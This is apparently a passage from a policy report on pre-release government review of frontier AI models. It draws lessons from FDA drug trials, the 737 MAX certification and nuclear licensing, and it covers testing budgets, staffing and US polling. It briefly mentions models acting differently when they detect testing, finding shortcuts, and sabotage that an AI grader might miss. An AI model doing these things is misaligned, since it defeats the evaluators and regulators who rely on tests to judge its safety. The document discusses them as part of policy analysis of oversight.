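The usual standard for a drug trial allows a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, examined how strict the standard should be, given the damage that each kind of mistake does. In simplified form, their method looks for the threshold that minimises:

(chance that the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm from side effects) + (chance that the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from the untreated disease)

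A looser threshold makes the first part larger and the second smaller. The full calculation also counts patients who receive a useless treatment during the trial. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) found that the best threshold was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 per cent, stricter than the usual standard.

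FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) used this work to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative", but the same work found the FDA's standard too loose for some diseases. The results also depend on assumptions about how many drugs in trials work and how much patients mind side effects.

An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to set different standards for different releases. It should demand more evidence for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, than for a hosted model. But a patient with pancreatic cancer takes a drug's risks in the hope of a cure, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Patients' willingness to accept risk is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI regulator should accept.

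Reviewers can also start from what they already know. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's description of a trial's starting assumptions as information that predates the study rather than subjective belief. An AI reviewer could likewise start from evidence about a model's predecessor, though this would be misleading if the new model's abilities had jumped suddenly.

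### How AI models differ from drugs

A drug trial has an endpoint, such as the share of patients alive after five years, which researchers choose before they begin. AI testers have no agreed equivalent. A score on a hacking exercise is only a stand-in for damage to real networks. The FDA also accepts stand-ins, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, more than one in ten new approvals since 1992 have relied on a stand-in. A drug company can later check whether patients live longer, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether a model causes a pandemic.

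A drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas the AI model Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on one test within a month. Unlike a drug, an AI model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

AI reviewers, like the FDA, would depend on what companies tell them. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* concludes that, for 10 of the 15 drugs it studied, the FDA had overlooked serious harms and manufacturers had hidden data. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to report dangerous reactions. Lawsuits were still needed after approval. In another case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer's 1993 report described tissue damage in mice given the company's product.

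### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* praises aircraft certification because US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. That figure omits foreign crashes of American-made aircraft. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

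The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, and the software forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

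The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of its checking, because it can't employ enough specialists. It used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it. Under rules adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can run its own certification unit and choose and manage the people in it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

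An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the officials who needed to know did not fully understand the change. A House committee reported in September 2020 that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

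After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency had warned pilots but let the planes keep flying, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. This supports the argument that regulators have more power before a product is in use. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual members of company certification units, told manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and set penalties for managers who interfere.

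An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate too. Independent verification organisations would at least keep the work away from the developer's own employees, though the developer would still pay for it. Whoever does the checking needs to hear about late changes, which are far more common in AI models than in aircraft.

Aviation has other advantages over AI. Engineers understand the forces on a wing, and the FAA expects a catastrophic failure of any one system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a language model. Investigators can also recover flight recorders after a crash, whereas someone who misuses a downloaded model may leave no record.

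### Why nuclear licensing was so slow

American utilities used to need one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so a utility could spend billions of dollars on a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973 and its full operating licence in 1989, but it never ran commercially. Local officials had refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the state had agreed with the utility to close the plant. Safety rules also changed while plants were being built, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work.

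The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because utilities had largely stopped applying. They stopped because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made construction expensive.

In 1989 the commission created a combined licence that a utility could obtain before it started building. Faster licensing alone would not have made two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia quick or cheap to build. Their owners applied for the licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Construction took more than ten years, with repeated building problems and the bankruptcy of the reactors' designer, Westinghouse. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

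NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, applied for certification of a design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. By then it wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval that came only in May 2025. AI developers could similarly want to release a newer model by the time an earlier one is approved.

Recent reforms aim to speed up decisions. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the commission to include efficiency in its mission and reduced the hourly fees it charges developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, which added to the political pressure on the agency. That December its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled. Nobody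 will know for years whether the faster reviews miss anything, because the reactors still have to be built and run.

Slow review would do more damage in AI than in nuclear power, even though the most famous examples of it are nuclear. A reactor can run for 60 years, so its owner may be able to recover the cost of waiting four years for approval. A frontier model could be obsolete before a review that long was half finished.

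### Deadlines and open-ended review

The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline can lead to false clearances, because officials may rush hard cases. But the cases of the cardiovascular drugs and the reactors suggest that if there is no effective time limit, officials can hold back a useful product without ever rejecting it.

In the earlier break-even example, which uses invented figures, a 30-day review that catches half of the dangerous models is worth $100 million more than it costs. A 60-day review would have to catch 80 per cent to have the same net benefit, while a ten-day review would need to catch only 30 per cent. Extra time is therefore worthwhile only if testers use it to catch many more dangerous models.

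Deadlines can also be flexible. When the FDA was short of staff, its director of new drugs let reviewers miss deadlines by up to two months, according to MM+M. For AI, a similar rule could let officials extend a 30-day window once, for a fixed period, if they published a specific reason.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine some drugs approved in busy periods before giving them final clearance. An AI reviewer could similarly limit a hosted model to selected customers while testers re-examined it. This wouldn't work for downloadable weights, because a single customer could publish them. Testers would have to re-examine those models before anyone outside the company received a copy.

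## Whether AI testing bodies have the means

A 30-day limit on reviews protects the public only if reviewers can finish the work in 30 days. That depends on their funding, staff, pay and computing power, their access to models and secret intelligence, and what the law lets them demand. Congress could provide some of these much more easily than others.

### Budgets

The American centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), has very little money. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work across NIST, its parent institute, in fiscal 2026, but at most $10 million for the centre. The centre also had a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, so the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put its budget at about $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated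 Press report, gave the budget as $10 million a year. It said this was about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, including money for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos. Congress was slow to act on the request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

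The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office behind the Fable 5 letter, received $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's 2027 bill would raise this to $414.2 million, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase alone is about 18 times the testing centre's annual budget. The two bodies aren't directly comparable, because the bureau also polices exports of chips and much else, but Congress spends far more on the office that can restrict a model than on the one that tests whether it is dangerous.

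Training one frontier model in 2024 cost its developer $100 million or more, which would fund the centre for ten years.

### What a larger centre would cost

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre. A "limited" centre costing $26 million a year could run basic tests on new American and foreign models. An "equipped" one costing $84 million could do all the tasks. The equipped centre would spend $24.6 million on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. The rest would pay for managers, support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads. If the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing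 as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that tests can go many years without major updates. Some tests have become too easy for leading models within months. If that continues, the centre will have to keep paying engineers to build new ones.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a second estimate of $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up the centre. The proposal includes high-security computing facilities. Testers don't need these if they access a model through its developer's servers, but a government that keeps copies of unreleased weights must protect those copies as well as the developer does.

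People who disagree about government approval of AI models often agree that the centre needs more money. Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, asks for at least $100 million a year and notes that the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act call for the same. Castro opposes a veto but also wants more funding for the centre, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to fund it better. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* repeats the call for at least $84 million and proposes letting the centre advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

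In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year.

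The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee. Adding its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing brings this to roughly $454,000. At that rate, the budgets under discussion would pay for very different numbers of people.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | Staff it would support |
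|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current allocation | 22 |
| $20 million | House Science Committee's bill | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, "equipped" centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Sexton's minimum and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

These are estimates of how many people the money could employ, including managers and support staff as well as testers. The centre's real headcount may differ.

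Developers could pay instead of taxpayers. If five laboratories shared the $84 million equally, each would owe about $17 million a year. The Institute for Progress suggests that a new NIST foundation could accept donations from industry. A compulsory fee would be safer, because a company unhappy with a test result could stop donating.

### Hiring and keeping experts

The Institute for Progress thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary civil-service maximum to compete with industry. NIST can do this under special rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded laboratory run by a contractor. Such laboratories can set their own salaries outside the civil-service pay scale.

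The centre has had trouble keeping even its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director has run the centre since then, in addition to running NIST. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. If the centre employs about 22 people, those three are about one in seven of its staff.

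Some observers told the Associated Press that moving officials closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The officials would report to two people, one of whom is the director of the White House science office. But that office has only 33 posts and a budget of $8 million, so it has few people to lend.

The centre also publishes less than it did. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still publishes other work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the extra help that an AI system gives someone attempting a task. Guidance can help other testers, but the public can't learn from it how a particular model performed.

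Governments and companies recruit from the same small group of experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the state office that receives developers' risk summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had earlier worked on AI policy in the White House, is now at OpenAI. All three are policy specialists, and three cases are too few to tell how often testers make similar moves. Testers who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but those who hope to work at one next may be reluctant to challenge it. Banning them from joining a developer soon after leaving government would reduce that reluctance, but it would also make government testing jobs, which already pay less than industry, even harder to fill.

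### Access and legal authority

American testing is voluntary, so a company can withdraw at any time, as Sexton points out. Access within the government has also been uneven. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and other vital systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic gave it to selected companies, according to the Institute for Progress.

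The centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and NIST says experts from across government can take part. But the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use secret intelligence in these tests don't yet exist in usable form.

More money would not by itself give testers legal authority. Britain's much better-funded institute still can't compel a developer to hand over a model. The European Commission has had such powers since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it with the help of outside experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included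 lawyers and economists and dealt with the whole AI Act, so only some of them could test a frontier model.

### How quickly a queue forms

If the American centre did nearly all of its 40-odd evaluations after signing its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month up to May 2026. NIST didn't say in its announcement how long the evaluations took or how many people worked on each, so the total doesn't show whether the centre could meet a deadline. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, which gives some idea of the work involved. Even 2,000 hours is 50 weeks of full-time work for one person.

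Suppose that five laboratories each submit four models a year, that each review takes 12 testers four weeks, and that a tester can spend 40 weeks a year on reviews. All these numbers are assumptions. The number of testers required is:

(20 models × 12 testers × 4 weeks) ÷ 40 weeks = 24 testers

They would form two teams, each reviewing ten models a year. The table shows what happens if the number of models or the length of a review changes.

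| Models a year | Weeks per review | Testers needed | Backlog after a year with only 24 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 24 | None |
| 40 | 4 | 48 | 20 models |
| 40 | 2 | 24 | None |
| 40 | 8 | 96 | 30 models |

If releases double to 40 a year and the staff stays the same, the queue grows by 20 models a year. If every model needed approval before release, one submitted six months after the increase would wait about six months for its review to begin, and one submitted after a year would wait a year. If the law instead allowed release once a deadline had passed, half of the models would be released without a full review. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which would require a government evaluation but let a developer launch if the evaluators ran out of time.

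A testing body with enough testers for an average week can still fall behind when companies launch at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both had new models ready in June 2026. If four models arrived in the same week, two teams would finish two reviews after four weeks and the other two after eight, well past a 30-day deadline. Reviewing all four at once would take 48 testers. Half of them would have no reviews to do in an average week, though they could build new tests instead.

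The current $10 million would support about 22 people in total, so the centre couldn't meet even the demand in the first row. An "equipped" centre would do better, because the $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field would pay for about 39 people, who could review 32 models a year if they did nothing else. But the Institute for Progress was estimating the cost of the Action Plan, which doesn't require a review of every release, so $84 million might not be enough if developers submitted 40 models a year for approval.

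Computing power could also run short. By the institute's percentages, an equipped centre would spend about $6 million a year on it. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt that used all 100 million tokens Britain's testers allowed for Mythos Preview would cost $1,000. A thousand such attempts on each of six models would use up the whole $6 million. Anthropic has promised computing power to government researchers, which would save public money but could also let a company influence how thoroughly officials tested its models.

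### Could AI do some of the testing?

If AI tools halved the time each review took, 24 testers could handle 40 models a year (third row of the table). Part of the work seems suited to such tools. Evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn, for instance, whether the model found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. A second model could read it all first and flag suspicious passages.

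The AI grader in the British study of Claude Opus 4.5 worked this way, but people still had to rule out its false alarms. The study didn't measure how many hours the grader saved, and a grader that missed real sabotage would save time but reduce safety. Developers can also use AI to build models faster. If they doubled their releases while testers halved the time per review, the government would need as many testers as before.

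### Should capacity come before power?

The Institute for Security and Technology gives good reasons to build up the testers first. Many of the duties in OpenAI's blueprint depend on testing methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Creating them would take years, while Congress could override state laws at once. If it did so too early, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked. Giving an agency a duty also doesn't guarantee that it can soon perform it. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled the definition of the incidents companies must report.

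Others reply that agencies get money only once the law requires them to do a job. The American centre's history supports this. The Action Plan recommends tasks for it without making them legally binding, and Congress has given it a ceiling on spending instead of a guaranteed minimum. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre would need and that he expected to have a better idea once the bill was ready for a vote. The centre will get neither duties nor capacity if Congress makes each a condition of the other.

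But a legal duty may take a long time to bring in enough money. Congress added user fees 30 years after it gave the FDA the power to approve drugs. The export-control bureau's large budget isn't clear evidence that a legal duty brings in money, since Congress may have given the bureau both money and power because it already cared about exports.

Congress could grant an agency its powers in stages. The agency would need few staff to demand safety records, require access to a model or collect a fee, and these powers would help it hire testers and learn what a review involves. A veto would require many more people, because every delay or mistake would then affect a release. Congress could start by requiring approval for only one model a year from each laboratory, then extend the requirement as the staff grew. In the example, that would be five models, which one team of 12 could review in 20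 weeks.

It could also delay the veto until the agency had completed, say, 90 per cent of its reviews on time for a year. That would protect developers from an unprepared regulator, but a president who opposed the veto could keep it from taking effect by refusing to hire testers. A fixed starting date would be harder to evade. If the veto applied to only a few models at first, a shortage of staff would also do less damage, though most releases would still go unchecked in the early years.

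## What the public wants and whom it trusts

Most American voters want AI models checked before release, which gives Congress more reason to fund testers and give them powers. But most Americans also doubt the government that would do the checking. In June 2026, 65 per cent of likely voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Four months earlier, 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

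If 65 per cent of a population wanted compulsory review and 67 per cent expected the government to regulate badly, at least 32 per cent (65 + 67 − 100) would hold both views. In another June poll, 80 per cent supported a power to block risky models, and using that figure in place of the 65 per cent raises the minimum to 47 per cent. These figures are rough because the pollsters asked different people different questions, but holding both views is clearly common.

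### Support for checks before release

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, interviewed people on 10 and 11 June, just before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. It asked eight questions about federal oversight. In five, people chose between a stricter and a lighter approach, and in the other three they said whether they supported a single proposal. Support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation. People preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach by 68 per cent to 20.

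The institute attributes this range to wording, but the questions also describe different policies, and someone could reasonably want safety standards without wanting national-security testing. Support was weaker among young voters, with only half of those under 35 preferring required to voluntary review.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports even larger majorities from a poll the company ran while Fable 5 was offline. Of the adults polled, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk".

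An earlier AI Policy Institute poll came closest to describing an approval regime. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73 per cent chose mandatory safety measures plus approval from a government board before deployment. Another 7 per cent chose no regulation, and the rest were unsure. But the question combined two policies, so people who wanted the safety measures without the board could not say so.

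Other pollsters asked about regulation more generally. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Gallup didn't ask which rules they had in mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much.

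Demand was still high in the autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, again "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025. Transformer's own poll, which Hashim and colleagues mention in their December newsletter, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown is a different policy from assessment, and a government could adopt either without the other.

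### The parties trade places

Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The table shows the percentage who said they had not too much confidence or none. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
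| The government, 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The government, 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies, 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies, 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Doubt about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, so the total hardly changed. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar total, with 63 per cent of registered voters lacking faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and says this has been largely consistent since 2023. Most Americans have therefore doubted the government on AI under both presidents, with Republicans more doubtful under Biden and Democrats more doubtful under Trump.

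Much of the change has little to do with AI. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. Republicans' trust in federal information rose much more than their trust in federal regulation of AI, which most of them still doubt.

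Support for checks before release doesn't divide the parties in the same way. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans were two points apart on a formal review process. Verasight found a three-point gap on the power to block a release. The gap was 24 points when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, with 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans agreeing. People answering Annenberg's question were judging the current government's record, whereas people asked about a proposed law can imagine it under whichever government they like.

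Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for the advocacy group in December 2025, asked registered voters how much they trusted "the Trump Administration" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Thirty-six per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 39 per cent didn't trust it at all. Changing the party in power might not raise trust much. In September 2026, 39 per cent of adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

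### What people doubt about the government

People can lack confidence in a regulator for opposite reasons. One person may expect officials to approve dangerous models, and another may expect them to block a company the president dislikes. Both would tell Pew that they had little confidence, so opponents of a veto can't assume that everyone in the 67 per cent agrees with them.

Several polls suggest that many Americans fear their government will do too little about AI. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News and YouGov, two-thirds of Americans said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, 2026). In an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54 per cent thought the same of Congress. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*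 (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, adds that 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter rules.

People who think officials are too relaxed have reason to want a law that makes them act, while those who expect officials to abuse a veto have reason to oppose one. None of these polls measured how many people expect such abuse, although it is the main objection of Londoño and other critics who distrust the state's motives.

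### Absolute and comparative trust

Absolute trust is how much confidence a person has in one institution on its own. Comparative trust is which of several institutions the person would rather rely on. Someone who rates their trust in the government at three out of ten and in AI companies at two has little absolute trust in either, but would rely on the government if the two disagreed about a model. That person could consistently want government review while doubting the government.

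Pew found that more people doubted the government than doubted companies in 2026, by 67 per cent to 59. This was true of both parties, although Democrats had doubted companies slightly more in 2024. But Pew asked about a different job for each, and a person might expect a company to behave responsibly most of the time and still not want it to be the only judge of its own product.

The government does better when pollsters ask people to choose between it and the companies. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, and about 15 per cent wanted the companies to have it. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose the government. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62 per cent preferred government-led standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones.

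Verasight also asked about the dispute over Fable 5. Thirty per cent trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 per cent did not know enough about it to say. Among the 44 per cent with an opinion, the government led by about two to one. Republicans favoured the government by 38 per cent to 9, though some of them may have been siding with their president rather than judging who was better at testing models.

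Americans seem to prefer independent experts to both the government and AI companies. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the companies themselves. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts were chosen by 48 per cent, a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration by 33 per cent and AI companies by 21 per cent, while 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list.

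These answers may not show support for the private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, because "independent experts" is an appealing label that doesn't specify who hires them. A respondent who chose them might not accept an auditor that the developer had picked and paid. The label also doesn't specify who would act on the findings. Experts could do all the testing while an official decided on release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, and a person could trust the experts without trusting the official.

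People can want a government they distrust to review AI models even if they trust the companies more, because government testing usually adds a second check to the developer's own. Suppose a company's tests stop 60 of every 100 dangerous models, and a mediocre government laboratory catches 10 of the remaining 40. Thirty dangerous models then reach the public instead of 40. Even someone who thinks the company is by far the better tester can want the government check, as long as the added protection outweighs the harm from delay and the company doesn't cut back its own testing in response.

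Whether people trust the government more than AI companies matters more once officials can veto a release. If a company says a model is safe and the government says it is dangerous, one of them has to prevail. Verasight's question about who should have the final say is therefore more relevant to a veto than Pew's questions about confidence. Even then, someone who thinks companies and the government are equally reliable may prefer the government to prevail, because a harmful release would be worse than an unnecessary delay.

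### Trust in other countries

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys covering more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia consistently trust their own governments most to regulate AI. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. People in the more trusting countries are also the most optimistic about AI, so their trust may reflect that optimism as much as any knowledge of regulators. In countries where criticising the government is risky, some respondents may also have overstated their trust.

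People may know little about the body they are judging. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), only 9 per cent of Australians surveyed had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute. When the only options were strict or minimal rules, 69 per cent chose strict rules, but when the survey also offered a balance between safety and innovation, that was the most popular choice.

### How much weight the figures can bear

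Few people have thought hard about who should test frontier models, and polls get more decisive results when they don't let people say they are unsure. Verasight's four published answers on disclosing safety tests, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100 per cent, so nobody is counted as unsure. When other questions in the same poll let people avoid taking a side, between 33 and 56 per cent did.

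This could explain much of the difference between the June polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release, 13 per cent opposed it and 16 per cent were unsure. Excluding the unsure group, support would be 85 per cent, close to the 89 per cent who supported independent review in Verasight's poll.

People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody gives them a reason to refuse. Asking them to choose between two policies reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute tested this with local data centres. It found that 57 per cent wanted a ban when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safety requirements. A pollster could similarly change the apparent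 support for an approval regime by choosing no regulation or well-funded testing without a veto as the alternative.

Most of the questions don't mention the downsides of a check. Gallup and Quinnipiac did mention slower development and still found very large majorities in favor, so a general warning about delay evidently doesn't deter many people. But neither said how long the delay would be or what people would go without. Verasight asked about blocking a system "found to pose a risk", which takes for granted that the reviewer is right. The question doesn't mention that a reviewer could block a safe system by mistake, and a strict reader could apply the quoted phrase to every frontier model, since they all pose some risk.

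Sponsors with a stake in the result paid for several of the surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73 per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development and that about as many wanted AI to be tested before deployment in the way medicines are. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. A sponsor can influence the answers through its choice of questions. The main surveys also differ in their methods.

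| Survey | Sponsor | Dates | Respondents and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025 | Nationally representative sample of adults |
| Pew Research Center | Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University of Pennsylvania centre | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, some by phone |
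| CBS News | CBS News, with YouGov | 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 adults, weighted to match the population |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute itself | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels |
| Verasight | The company itself | 18–19 June 2026 (18–29 June in its first report) | 1,690 adults, recruited by post, text message and online |
| AP-NORC | Associated Press and NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, online and by phone |
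| Quinnipiac University Poll | The university | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults |
| Navigator Research | The project itself | Early October 2026 | Americans nationwide |

People on an opt-in panel have signed up to answer surveys, often for rewards, so they may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age or past vote doesn't correct. The AI Policy Institute's margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't cover errors caused by those differences. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat a set of its questions, and the similar results are some reassurance about its panel. But YouGov used exactly the same wording, so the repeat couldn't test whether the wording had influenced the answers. The institute also interviewed likely voters, and Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that voters favour government regulation of AI more than non-voters do,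 so a sample of all adults might have been less supportive.

None of these faults is likely to have created the majorities. Pollsters with different sponsors, samples and questions all found that far more people want stricter rules than looser ones. The evidence is weaker on the details a legislator needs, such as who should test, whether the tester should have a veto and how long a company should wait. AI also matters less to most voters than these percentages suggest. Navigator Research found in October that only 21 per cent put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress, though that was three times the share in December 2025.

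### A survey to test the explanation

To find out why people want review from a government they distrust, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both review and trust. The pollster could first ask them to rate how well the government and the developers would each judge whether a new model is safe. Separate questions would then cover whether each is competent, honest and willing to act, which would distinguish people who expect a lax regulator from those who expect a vindictive one.

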